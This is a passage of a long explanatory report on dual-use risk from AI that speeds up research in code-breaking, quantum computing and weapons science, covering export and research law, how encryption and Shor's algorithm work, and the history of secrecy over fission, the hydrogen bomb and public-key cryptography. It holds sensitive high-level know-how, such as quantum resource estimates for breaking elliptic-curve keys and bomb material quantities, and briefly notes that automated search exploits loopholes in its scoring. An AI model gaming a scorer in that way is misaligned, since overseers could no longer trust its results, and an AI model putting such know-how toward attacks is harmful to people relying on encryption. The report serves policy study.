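# Dual-use risk from AI that speeds up research in cryptanalysis, quantum computing and weapons-related science

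## What dual-use means when AI speeds up science

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, announced with two other federal bodies that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but they linked the discoveries to a wider change in which AI models have begun to solve open problems in mathematics, which digital communications rely on for their security.

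Dual-use research produces results that serve both peaceful purposes and weapons, code-breaking or other attacks. The two uses are often inseparable. A number theorist who finds a faster way to factor large integers advances mathematics but also weakens the encryption on a bank's website. If a chemist builds a model to predict which drug candidates are poisonous, someone else can use it to look for poisons.

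Spillover is the movement of a method or result from civilian research to military or hostile use. It can happen without the researcher intending harm, and often without the researcher knowing. According to WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), overseeing biological research is difficult partly because many researchers may not recognise when their own work has this potential.

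AI systems now do some of the research in dual-use fields such as code-breaking, quantum computer design, the simulation of nuclear explosions and the design of toxic molecules. How much that matters depends on uplift, meaning how much better or faster people complete a dangerous task with AI than without it. Uplift is a comparison, so a model's knowledge alone does not establish it. If 10 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine, and 15 of 100 complete it with a chatbot, the uplift is five percentage points. Real evidence is usually less clear. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Such a result is much weaker evidence of uplift than a measured difference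 would be.

### What the law means by "dual-use"

The history of the term "dual-use" explains some of the confusion around it. Righetti and Boulanin (2026), in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, trace it to the US Office of Technology Assessment, which used it in the 1990s to point out that the technologies behind weapons of mass destruction also had civilian purposes. Specialists in arms and export control still use it roughly that way, for technology with both civilian and military uses. In wider debates about technology, it now covers almost any well-meant work that somebody could use to cause harm.

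Export law uses the narrow sense of dual-use and applies it to items. Under BIS's *Part 730*, the opening part of the US Commerce Department's export rules, a dual-use item has both civil uses and uses in terrorism, the military or weapons of mass destruction. The European Union has a similar definition. According to EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the official summary of the EU regulation, an annex lists the items that need a licence, from nuclear materials to lasers to "telecommunications and information security". An unlisted item still needs a licence if the buyer intends it for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon.

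Export controls on dual-use technology cover information as well as physical goods. The US rules treat an oral briefing to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, if it releases controlled technology. The EU counts a researcher who sends such technology abroad electronically as an exporter. But CFG's *Double-edged tech*, a policy brief from a European think tank, points out that the EU regulation and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on dual-use exports, both exclude software that is "generally available to the public". So a program that would need a licence if sent in a private email may need none once its author has posted it publicly.

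Life-science policy applies the idea of dual use to experiments. For years the US government oversaw "dual use research of concern". The University of Maine's *Dual Use Research of Concern (DURC) and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* preserves the definition, which covers research reasonably expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could misapply "directly" to pose a significant threat. The word "directly" keeps the category from covering most of biology. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the old policy in July 2026, according to ASPR, the federal health-preparedness office that published the new one. The new policy defines the danger by seven outcomes, including making a biological agent more transmissible, making it resistant to treatment, and bringing back an extinct one. Research that seeks or risks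 such an outcome, and that could seriously harm society, cannot receive federal money.

That policy does not prohibit purely computational research, including the use of software to design novel biological agents, unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make what the software designed. The US government assigned a group of officials to monitor the use of AI in the computational research that the policy permits.

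AI policy uses "dual-use" in another sense, to describe a model's abilities. A 2023 US executive order, since repealed, applied the term to large general-purpose foundation models that might help with biological weapons, exploit software flaws, deceive the public or replicate themselves. Some of those abilities have no particular connection with the military. CFG notes that the EU's AI Act does not use the term for models.

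If a general-purpose AI model found a proof that some widely used code is weak, how export law treated the proof would depend on who receives it and whether it is already public. The life-science policy would not apply. Rules about AI models would cover the model and its abilities, but would do little to regulate the proof itself.

### Three ways AI speeds up research

Talk of AI "accelerating science" lumps together at least three techniques, and they carry over to hostile uses in different ways.

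One is the imitation of a slow simulation. To find the drag on a new car body, an engineer's software divides the surrounding air into millions of small cells and solves the equations of flow across all of them, which can take hours or days for a single shape. With the results of enough finished runs, the engineer can train a neural network, called a surrogate model, to predict the drag of a new shape in about a second. One team can then look at thousands of shapes in the time it used to spend on a few. The predictions get unreliable for shapes unlike the ones in the training data, so a careful engineer reruns the slow simulation on the promising designs.

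Another is search against an automatic score. A language model writes a candidate solution, usually as a short program, and an evaluator runs it and returns a number. The best candidates go back to the model, which builds on them in the next round. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) names FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two Google DeepMind systems, as examples. FunSearch wrote rules for packing items of different sizes into as few bins as possible, and the score was the number of bins used.

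This approach depends on the evaluator, which has to use little compute because the loop calls it thousands of times, and has to be strict because the search will exploit any loophole in the scoring. Long and colleagues ran a public competition to shrink part of a code-breaking quantum circuit. Their evaluator had to check that a circuit gave the right answer, and also that it left no residue in its scratch memory and no stray quantum phase. Leftover residue or a stray phase would ruin the circuit inside a larger quantum computation, and ordinary tests of inputs and outputs would miss both. They argue that where a sound evaluator exists, the bottleneck can shift from implementing ideas by hand to producing and verifying them.

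Reasoning through an open problem is harder to automate because there is no numerical measure of how close an unfinished proof is to being right. Mathematical olympiads are a small, harmless example, in which contestants have to find an argument about triangles or prime numbers, for instance, with no hint along the way that their approach will work. Bengio and colleagues reported gold-medal performance by leading AI systems on such questions. Those questions have known answers, whereas the December 2026 statement from the NSA and its partners concerns models that solve problems nobody had solved before.

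These techniques differ in how easily they spill over into other fields. A surrogate model for car aerodynamics is of little use for anything except airflow. Building one for another process requires data from that process, and the data on nuclear explosions are mostly secret. A search loop is easier to repurpose, because its user only has to change how results are scored. General reasoning needs the least adaptation. A model that learned to prove theorems about abstract algebra can work on the algebra in an encryption system without retraining, and the US agencies seem to have had this kind of spillover in mind.

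### From a result to a harm

Before a scientific result can cause harm, somebody has to have the idea, check that it is right, engineer it into something that works, obtain the materials or hardware, and use it against a target. Righetti and Boulanin make a similar point about robots when they call a theoretical paper less "misuse ready" than a mature software package, because the paper leaves its reader more work to do. They focus on the resources and methods a person needs to obtain, modify and misuse the work.

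AI may greatly shorten one stage between an idea and a working weapon or attack while leaving the next unchanged. To use invented figures, suppose a weapon needs two years for the idea, six months of checking, three years of engineering and six years to acquire the materials, one after another, or eleven and a half years in total. An AI system that cuts the time for the idea to a week saves about 17 per cent of the total. Suppose an attack on a code needs the same two years for the idea and six months of checking, but then only one month of programming and no special materials. The same AI system cuts the total from 31 months to about seven, a saving of about 77 per cent.

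That arithmetic treats the links as independent, but they are not fully independent. A new idea can reduce the hardware that an attack requires. If someone finds a quantum algorithm that does the same job with half the qubits, a machine that can run it will arrive sooner, even without any improvement in hardware. AI can also make a link take longer, for example by producing hundreds of plausible but wrong designs a day that people then have to check.

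Code-breaking is the extreme case of a short chain from research to harm, because the result can itself be the attack. A fast method for factoring large numbers on an ordinary computer, for example, would fit in a few pages. Anyone who could program could copy it for free, run it, and easily check it by testing whether it recovers a private key from a public one. It could work on past messages as well as future ones. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA believes adversaries are "already collecting encrypted information" in the hope of reading it later. Publishing such a method to warn defenders would also give it to attackers.

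Some attacks, however, reduce the required work only slightly and leave it infeasible. Others need a larger quantum computer than anyone has built, so hardware is the bottleneck.

Nuclear weapons are near the other end. The basic physics of a fission bomb has been in the open literature for decades, but a lack of plutonium or highly enriched uranium stops most would-be builders. International inspectors treat about 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly the amount from which someone could make a bomb. Producing that much takes reactors and reprocessing plants, or a large enrichment plant. These are expensive and hard to hide, and no theoretical result can replace them. Righetti and Boulanin judge that both nuclear and biological weapons are within reach of only a few well-resourced actors, such as states. That judgement is more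 open to dispute for biology, where the materials are easier to obtain, and studies of uplift try to test it.

Faster weapons simulation and faster codebreaking are likely to benefit different groups. A faster simulation of a nuclear explosion mostly helps a government that already has the plutonium, laboratories and old test data, while a new way to break a common code helps anyone who learns of it. Governments have mostly controlled dangerous technology by monitoring physical goods, and codebreaking gives them less to monitor. CFG makes the same point about AI itself, where people can share data, algorithms and models with almost no effort, but chips are physical and traceable.

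### What encryption and signatures do

Cryptography protects bank logins, phone calls and Wi-Fi networks. It also protects cars and city power grids from hackers, according to *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026). Most of this protection comes from a few kinds of cryptographic tool.

A symmetric cipher uses one secret key both to scramble a message and to unscramble it. The most common is AES, which protects most web traffic and stored files. It is fast, but both parties must already share the key, and a first-time shopper and an online shop do not. Public-key encryption solves this with a pair of keys. The shop publishes one, which anyone can use to scramble a message, and keeps the other private, since only that key can unscramble it. Because public-key encryption is slow, a browser typically uses it only to agree on a new symmetric key and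 then switches to AES.

A digital signature also uses a pair of keys, but with the roles reversed. The owner of the private key signs, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A phone checks for the maker's signature before installing a software update, and Bitcoin's network checks for the coin owner's signature before accepting a payment. An attacker who breaks encryption can read other people's messages, including old ones the attacker had stored. Forging signatures lets an attacker pass off malware as an official update or spend someone else's coins.

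Cryptographers measure the strength of these systems in bits. A system has *n* bits of security if the best known attack needs about 2ⁿ operations, so each extra bit doubles the attacker's work. The common target is 128 bits, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸ operations. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would need around 11 trillion years to complete them, nearly 800 times the age of the universe. An attack a thousand times faster would be a scientific achievement, but it would remove only about ten bits of security and would still take about ten billion years on the same computer. A cipher reported as "weakened" may therefore still be impractical to break.

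A good symmetric cipher has about as many bits of security as its key has bits, because an attacker can do little better than try every key. Public-key systems have fewer bits of security than their key length, because each relies on a particular mathematical problem that is easy in one direction and apparently hard in the other, and an attacker can work on that problem instead of guessing the key.

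The security of RSA, the oldest public-key system in wide use, depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Multiplying 53 by 61 to get 3,233 is easy, and recovering 53 and 61 from 3,233 takes a little longer. When the primes are hundreds of digits long, multiplying them still takes an instant, but recovering them from their product is infeasible. Known factoring methods are much better than guessing, so RSA needs a key of about 3,072 bits to reach 128 bits of security.

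Elliptic-curve systems reach comparable security with 256-bit keys. Bitcoin's curve, for example, consists of the pairs of whole numbers (*x*, *y*) that satisfy *y*² = *x*³ + 7, where all arithmetic wraps around at a fixed 256-bit prime. A rule for "adding" two points on the curve gives a third. The private key is a number *k*, and the public key is the point *P* obtained by adding a standard point *G* to itself *k* times. Computing *P* from *k* takes a few hundred steps, since one can keep doubling. Long and colleagues estimate that recovering *k* from *P* takes roughly 2¹²⁸ operations, which is about the square root of the number of points on the curve.

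Lattice-based cryptography relies on the difficulty of a geometric problem. A lattice is a regular grid of points, like the corners of floor tiles but in hundreds of dimensions, and the problem is to find the grid point closest to a given spot. Someone who knows a set of short directions that generate the grid can find that point with little more than rounding, but someone who knows only long, nearly parallel directions that generate the same grid has no practical way to find it. The US post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use close relatives of this problem. Their lattices have a repeating pattern, which keeps the keys short but gives an attacker extra structure to exploit.

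Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Each is assumed to be hard (a "hardness assumption"), mainly because able people have tried for decades to find a fast method and failed. That is decent evidence, but it is less reassuring when a new kind of problem-solver appears, because it only shows what the people who tried could not do.

### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that solves both factoring and the elliptic-curve problem efficiently. It works by finding the period of a repeating sequence, which is the number of steps before the sequence starts over. To factor 15, for example, one can divide successive powers of 7 by 15 and keep the remainders. These are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the period is 4. The remainder halfway through the period is 4, and subtracting 1 and adding 1 gives the factors,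 3 and 5. Some starting numbers don't work, and then one tries another. For a number hundreds of digits long, the period is far too large for an ordinary computer to find by stepping through the sequence. A quantum computer can put all the exponents into a superposition, a combined state of many values at once, and then use interference to cancel the wrong answers. This leaves a result from which the period and then the factors can be worked out with school arithmetic.

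The elliptic-curve version of Shor's algorithm looks for a repetition that encodes *k*. Long and colleagues describe a design that needs only 28 point additions on a 256-bit curve, each acting on a superposition. The best known classical attack needs about 2¹²⁸ additions. Longer keys would not protect these systems, because the work Shor's algorithm requires grows too slowly with key length.

Shor's algorithm doesn't work against AES, which has no such repetition to find. Grover's algorithm, a quantum search method, speeds up guessing a symmetric key, but at best from 2ⁿ steps to about 2ⁿᐟ² for an n-bit key, so doubling the key length restores the margin. No one has found a way to use Shor's algorithm against the lattice standards, and resistance to it was a condition of their selection. Confidence in that resistance, too, comes from failed attacks rather than a proof.

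A code-breaking quantum computer is one large and reliable enough to run Shor's algorithm on real keys. Reliability is harder to achieve than size. A physical qubit is a single hardware unit, such as one trapped atom or one small superconducting circuit, and it makes errors far too often for a long calculation. Engineers combine many physical qubits into one logical qubit, whose errors can be detected and corrected. The other scarce resource is the Toffoli gate, which flips one bit only if two others are both 1. Arithmetic needs enormous numbers of these gates, and in most error-correction schemes each one uses up specially prepared quantum states that take substantial computing resources to make.

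Estimates of the resources an attack needs therefore tend to give two numbers, the most logical qubits in use at once and the total number of Toffoli gates. Long and colleagues started their competition with a circuit that used 2,715 logical qubits and nearly four million Toffoli gates for one point addition, so 28 additions would take roughly 110 million gates before overheads. They scored entries by multiplying the two numbers for a single addition. This score doesn't account for how many gates can run at the same time or how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs, so halving it would reduce the resources an attack needs without necessarily halving the size of the machine.

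## Secrecy and openness in nuclear physics and cryptography, 1939 to 2021

Scientists and governments were withholding dangerous results long before AI could produce any. Physicists tried to keep research on nuclear fission secret in 1939, and British and American intelligence agencies tried to do the same with cryptography from the 1970s. In most of these cases, others eventually made the same discovery, so we can tell how long the secret lasted and, more roughly, how useful the delay was.

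### Silence on fission, 1939 to 1940

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear chain reactions in 1933, five years before anybody knowingly split a uranium nucleus. In such a reaction, a neutron breaks up a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that break up further nuclei. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, a 1976 history drawn largely from the physicists' own papers, by 1935 Szilard wanted to share dangerous results only among nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. They also thought his chain reaction wouldn't work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

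When news of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep such work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" In recollections printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard said both men thought they were being cautious, but Fermi took that to mean playing down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard took it to mean assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

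Physicists did not yet know how many neutrons each fission releases. A chain reaction grows if, on average, more than one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, and dies out if fewer than one does. By mid-March Fermi, Szilard and their colleagues had detected the neutrons and put the number at about two (the true figure is about 2.5). They asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. Szilard's friends then proposed that all physicists outside the dictatorships do the same. Journals would still receive papers, to establish who had been first, but would not print them. Manuscripts would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists and a rival group in Washington agreed, as did Niels Bohr, though he doubted the plan would work.

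Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused to join the secrecy pact. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the bomb project, attributes this to a single letter that had already appeared in the *Physical Review*. Weart gives a fuller and more believable explanation, based partly on the French team's recollections. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle, doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and needed early results to raise money for nuclear power. A muddled American news release had also led his group to think that the key finding was already public. On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The estimate was too high, but it convinced physicists in Britain and Germany that they should alert their governments.

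One laboratory was enough to break the agreement. It's less clear how much the agreement could have hidden, since *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery of fission, reports that it was common knowledge in 1939 that a bomb had come closer.

A second attempt to restrict publication went better. In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step on the route from uranium to plutonium, without realizing its relevance to bombs, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, a member of a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors asking them to send him any paper on fission before printing it. His group circulated the papers by mail, released the harmless ones and kept the rest, which he expected to publish eventually under their original dates. The government took no part. Weart found that within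 a few weeks the physicists had total control over American publication on fission. A wartime item in TIME reported that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one because there was so little new, nonsecret research. In *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits “private”*, realmscape quotes an investor who compared this episode with Google's decision in 2026 to withhold its code-breaking quantum circuits.

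The best evidence that the silence mattered comes from measurements of carbon. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the figure. Fermi objected angrily, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and Fermi did not publish. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never got enough of.

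Weart suggests that publishing the carbon figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. That's possible, but the German project had other problems. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Kelly, 2018), the historian David Holloway said he had seen an estimate that about 1,000 people worked on the whole German effort. When the armaments minister asked Werner Heisenberg in 1942 how much money he needed, Heisenberg named a very small sum.

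Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to hold back a May 1940 paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new fissile element, later named plutonium. This gained much less time. In July 1940, about two months after Turner, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported to the German army that a reactor could make a new explosive element, though he got its position in the periodic table wrong by one place.

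### What the silence gave away

An outsider who notices that publication has stopped can guess why. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, was still trying to follow uranium research in 1941 and 1942. According to *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, an encyclopedia entry, he noticed that articles on it had disappeared from foreign journals and concluded that other countries were keeping the work secret because they were building a bomb. He wrote to senior scientists, officials and Stalin.

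The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2011), in *Lessons from Suppressing Research*, calls this arguably the crucial factor in the Soviet decision to go ahead. In his view, the Americans hid the details but revealed "the high-order bit", that the subject was worth pursuing even in wartime. This is a good point about secrecy in general, but there is little evidence that it decided this case. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's profile *Georgy Flerov*, it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter.

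The Soviet government also had better information than Flyorov's. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a uranium bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent had got its report to Moscow by October. Holloway told Kelly that nothing came of it at first, partly because the German army was closing in and partly because Lavrentiy Beria, who ran Soviet intelligence, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after separate intelligence arrived about German work.

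Open publication had also helped. Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, published a method for calculating critical mass, the smallest amount of material that will sustain an explosive chain reaction, after wondering whether he should. In 1940 he and Otto Frisch used it in a secret memorandum to show that a bomb needed kilograms of highly enriched uranium, not tons. This was Britain's most important nuclear secret. In the Soviet Union, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton started from the same published paper and had arrived at 10 kilograms by the time Germany invaded in June 1941, little more than a year after the memorandum.

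Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb was possible, and Stalin turned the Soviet bomb project into a crash programme. The hard part then was getting enough uranium. In August 1945 the Soviet leadership didn't know where it would find it. By 1951, according to official figures cited by Holloway, about half of the project's 600,000 or more workers were mining uranium or looking for it.

### Restricted data and the *Progressive* case

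The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, created a new category of secret information called "restricted data". It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and on the use of that material to produce energy, except data that the government has expressly removed from the category. Such information is "born secret", meaning that it is secret from the moment it exists, even if nobody has marked it as classified. On the government's reading, this applies even when a private citizen works it out from library books.

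Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, tested that reading in 1979. He believed that secrecy discouraged ordinary people from debating nuclear weapons. Over two years he read public sources, talked to physicists and former laboratory staff, and pieced together the idea Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found in 1951, that X-rays from an exploding fission bomb can compress a separate package of fusion fuel. When *The Progressive*, a left-wing magazine, prepared to print his article, the government sued to stop it.

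Judge Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide to the hydrogen bomb, because building one takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build a bomb sooner, and he held that time could matter a great deal in itself. He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would do damage to press freedom that could be repaired later, whereas wrongly allowing it might help to bring on a nuclear war. He blocked the technical passages because of this "disparity of risk".

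A judge could use that argument to suppress almost anything with a small chance of leading to catastrophe, so the argument needs a decent estimate of how much publication adds to the risk. The experts in this case disagreed. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not contain the design. Morland recalls in *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, a weapon designer at the Livermore laboratory, thought the magazine should be free to publish and became the defence's star witness.

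The ban lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. It ended when other newspapers printed the secret. The government then gave up and the magazine ran the article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*. In *From classified to commonplace*, a 2008 history of the hydrogen bomb secret, Wellerstein thinks officials backed down because they might have lost. Their withdrawal left the "born secret" rule in place, and no higher court decided whether it can bind a citizen who has never seen a classified document.

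Wellerstein points out that after Morland's article was published, no new country built a hydrogen bomb for the rest of the Cold War, with the possible exception of Israel. This is weak evidence of publication's effect, since few countries had the fission weapons they would have needed first. But it fits the judge's concession that a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base better than his fear that the article could help other countries build one. Countries with the means hadn't needed the article. Soviet designers had found the same principle by 1954, three years after Teller and Ulam and, as far as historians can tell, largely on their own.

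### Codes found twice

Cryptography needs no scarce material like plutonium, so anyone who wants to hold back an advance has to rely on secrecy alone. In 1970 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, argued that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. He had no practical way to do it, but his colleague Cocks (1973) supplied one in *A Note on 'Non-Secret Encryption'*.

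In Cocks's scheme the receiver picks two secret primes, *P* and *Q*, and announces only their product, *N*. The sender raises the message, a number smaller than *N*, to the power *N*, divides the result by *N* and sends the remainder. With *P* = 3 and *Q* = 5, *N* is 15, and the message 7 becomes 13. The receiver can use the primes to recover the message. In this example, the cube of 13 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5, and 13 itself leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. The only number below 15 that leaves both those remainders is 7. An eavesdropper who knows *N* but not the primes has no known quick way to recover the message without factoring *N*.

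This is close to a special case of RSA, which Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described publicly in 1977. A third GCHQ employee, Malcolm Williamson, worked out in 1974 how two people can agree on a key over an open line. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published that method in 1976, together with the general idea of public-key cryptography. Ellis was about six years ahead of the open literature, Cocks three and a half, and Williamson between two and three.

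GCHQ kept its discovery of public-key cryptography secret until 1997, as the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* records. Diffie accepted that the British had made the discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. But the agency seems to have done little with it. Ellis once told Diffie, in a remark that Bellovin repeats, "You did more with it than we did". Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, argues that the British did not see their discovery as a way to manage keys, and never thought of digital signatures, because a military network doesn't have the problems of strangers doing business with each other.

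Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret much longer. The attacker obtains the encryptions of many pairs of messages, chosen so that the two messages in each pair always differ in the same way, and compares the outputs. A strong cipher makes the differences between outputs look random, but if certain differences turn up too often, the attacker can use them to work out parts of the key.

IBM's cryptographers knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while they were designing DES, the cipher that became the US standard in 1977. They chose its internal tables to resist the attack and, after discussions with the NSA, did not explain why. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, wrote in 1994 that an explanation would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir discovered it independently and published it in 1990. Before then, outsiders suspected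 that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the tables, and designers elsewhere kept producing ciphers that the attack could break. One was FEAL, which a Japanese telephone company introduced in 1987 and which Biham and Shamir broke easily.

### The NSA and university cryptographers

By the mid-1970s universities were doing research in cryptography that the NSA had regarded as its own business. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the IEEE, the professional society for electrical engineers, to warn that members who published or presented work on cryptography without a licence might be breaking arms-export rules, which treated cryptography as a munition. Meyer signed as a private member, but reporters soon learned that he worked for the NSA, which denied having asked him to write. At a symposium that October, Hellman presented his students' papers himself because Stanford's lawyers thought a professor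 would be easier to defend than a student. The following year Justice Department lawyers advised that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, made his case publicly, which no head of the agency had done before. He warned that open research could help foreign governments strengthen their codes and find weaknesses in American ones. In 1978 he suggested that the NSA might need the kind of authority over cryptography that the Department of Energy had over atomic research. Such authority could have made new ciphers "born secret" too. Congress passed no such law. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system instead. Researchers could send their papers to the NSA before publication, and the agency could request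 cuts but not require them. George Davida, a member of the group, dissented. In 1978 the government had imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device he was trying to patent, then lifted it after protests.

Bellovin judges that the voluntary system failed to stop or even slow research. Breit's committee had also been voluntary, but it had advantages that the NSA lacked. Only a few groups worked on fission in 1940, most of them feared the same enemy, and the censors were fellow physicists who intended to publish the papers later. Cryptographers in 1981 worked in peacetime and were spread across several countries, and the review was offered by an agency whose job included breaking codes.

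Bellovin thinks the NSA came out ahead anyway ("they've won by losing"), because its larger mission was to protect the country and civilian cryptography helped it do so. In the 1990s criminals cloned mobile phones, largely so that drug dealers could make anonymous calls, until phone networks stopped them with cryptographic authentication.

### Classified or unrestricted

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told scientists that papers in other fields, such as computing and lasers, might also need review before publication. If they didn't cooperate, he said, a "tidal wave" of public anger would bring harsher laws. That year a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, found that the Soviet Union was gaining a good deal from Western technology, but that very little of this gain came through open scientific communication.

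President Reagan responded with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. Those results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over such research when it is federally funded, the government has to classify it. Unless a statute allows it, the government cannot fund open research and then ask the researcher to withhold part of it.

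Supporters of the rule like its clarity. Researchers can find out before they start whether their work is restricted, and universities can let foreign students into the laboratory without asking what each one may read. Classification is also a nuisance for the government, which gives officials a reason to use it sparingly, whereas they could easily attach a vague label such as "sensitive" to anything. If the United States stays safe mainly by keeping ahead, as the Corson panel thought, slowing its own scientists down does it more harm than good.

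The main objection to the directive is that it leaves no middle category for work that is too dangerous to publish but useless if the people who need it can't see it. In December 2011, for example, US advisers asked two journals to leave out details of experiments that had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread between ferrets. Public health laboratories needed those details to know which mutations to watch for, but it would have been hard to share them only with the people who needed them. In an interview that Bellovin quotes, Ron Fouchier, one of the scientists, said that well over 100 organisations and probably 1,000 experts ought to have the details, and that once more than ten people know something it is "on the street". The advisers changed their minds in March 2012, and the papers came out in full.

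Export law is one of the statutes that can override the directive, and in the 1990s it covered encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program he had written, and officials told him he needed an arms-export licence. By 1994 the department allowed Americans to export a printed book of encryption code but refused a licence for a disk with the same code on it. Bernstein sued in 1995. A district judge ruled that source code is speech, and in 1999 two of three appeals judges agreed that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew that decision so that a larger panel could rehear the case but, as with *The Progressive*, officials backed down before a court could settle the principle. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing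 never took place.

NSDD-189 has survived several reviews. In 2019 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, considered the risks of foreign influence, especially from China, on American research and advised against intermediate controls on fundamental research. A presidential memorandum of January 2021 focused on making researchers disclose foreign funding and affiliations.

### How long the secrets lasted, and who paid for them

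| Secret result | First found by | Found again by | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reactor can make bomb material | Turner, May 1940 | Von Weizsäcker, July 1940 | About 2 months |
| A uranium bomb needs only kilograms | Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | Zeldovich and Khariton, 1941 | About 1 year |
| Design of the hydrogen bomb | Teller and Ulam, 1951 | Soviet designers, 1954 | About 3 years |
| Encryption based on factoring | Cocks, 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | About 3½ years |
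| The idea of public-key cryptography | Ellis, 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 | About 6 years |
| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

These delays vary too much for an average to mean anything. Much of the variation probably comes from how many capable people were working on the same problem. Several countries had strong teams on fission in 1940, whereas very few people outside governments and IBM were analysing ciphers in 1974. Luck mattered too, as the German mistake about carbon shows. The table leaves out secrets that nobody has yet rediscovered or declassified, so it probably makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

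The burdens of secrecy often fell on people other than those who chose it. Szilard saw this early and suggested to the government's uranium committee that young physicists who gave up publishing should get extra salary, since they had no reputation to fall back on. Ellis died in November 1997, weeks before GCHQ made his work public. During the debate over whether to build the hydrogen bomb, according to Wellerstein, officials discussed only in private how American cities, clustered along the coasts, were more vulnerable to such a weapon than Soviet ones, so the people who lived in those cities had no part in the discussion.

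Secrecy harms defenders more directly in cryptography than in nuclear physics. Knowing how many neutrons carbon absorbs doesn't help anybody protect a city, but an engineer who has never heard of an attack can't design against it. Around 1990 Bellovin found a way to corrupt the stored records that computers use to look up internet addresses. He showed the paper only to trusted colleagues and to CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to security problems. He published it only after the attack had turned up in real use, through a leak, a theft or somebody else's rediscovery. He concluded that waiting had mainly delayed the countermeasures, and that he had been wrong to do it.

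## AI tools and chemical and biological weapons, 2022 to 2026

The first widely noticed demonstration that AI could help with weapons research came from a drug company in 2022, and most of the testing and policy of the next few years also concerned chemistry and biology, for several reasons. Drug companies already had models that predict toxicity, because they need to know early whether a candidate drug would poison patients. Treaties ban chemical and biological weapons, and arms-control specialists were already meeting regularly to discuss new technology. Language models also became good at answering questions about biology before they could do original mathematics, so in 2022 few people had reason to worry about AI breaking codes.

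Biology soon got more attention than chemistry. Bengio and colleagues note that evaluators have done less work on chemical risks. The likely reason is that pathogens, unlike poisons, can copy themselves and spread from person to person.

### A drug-discovery program in reverse

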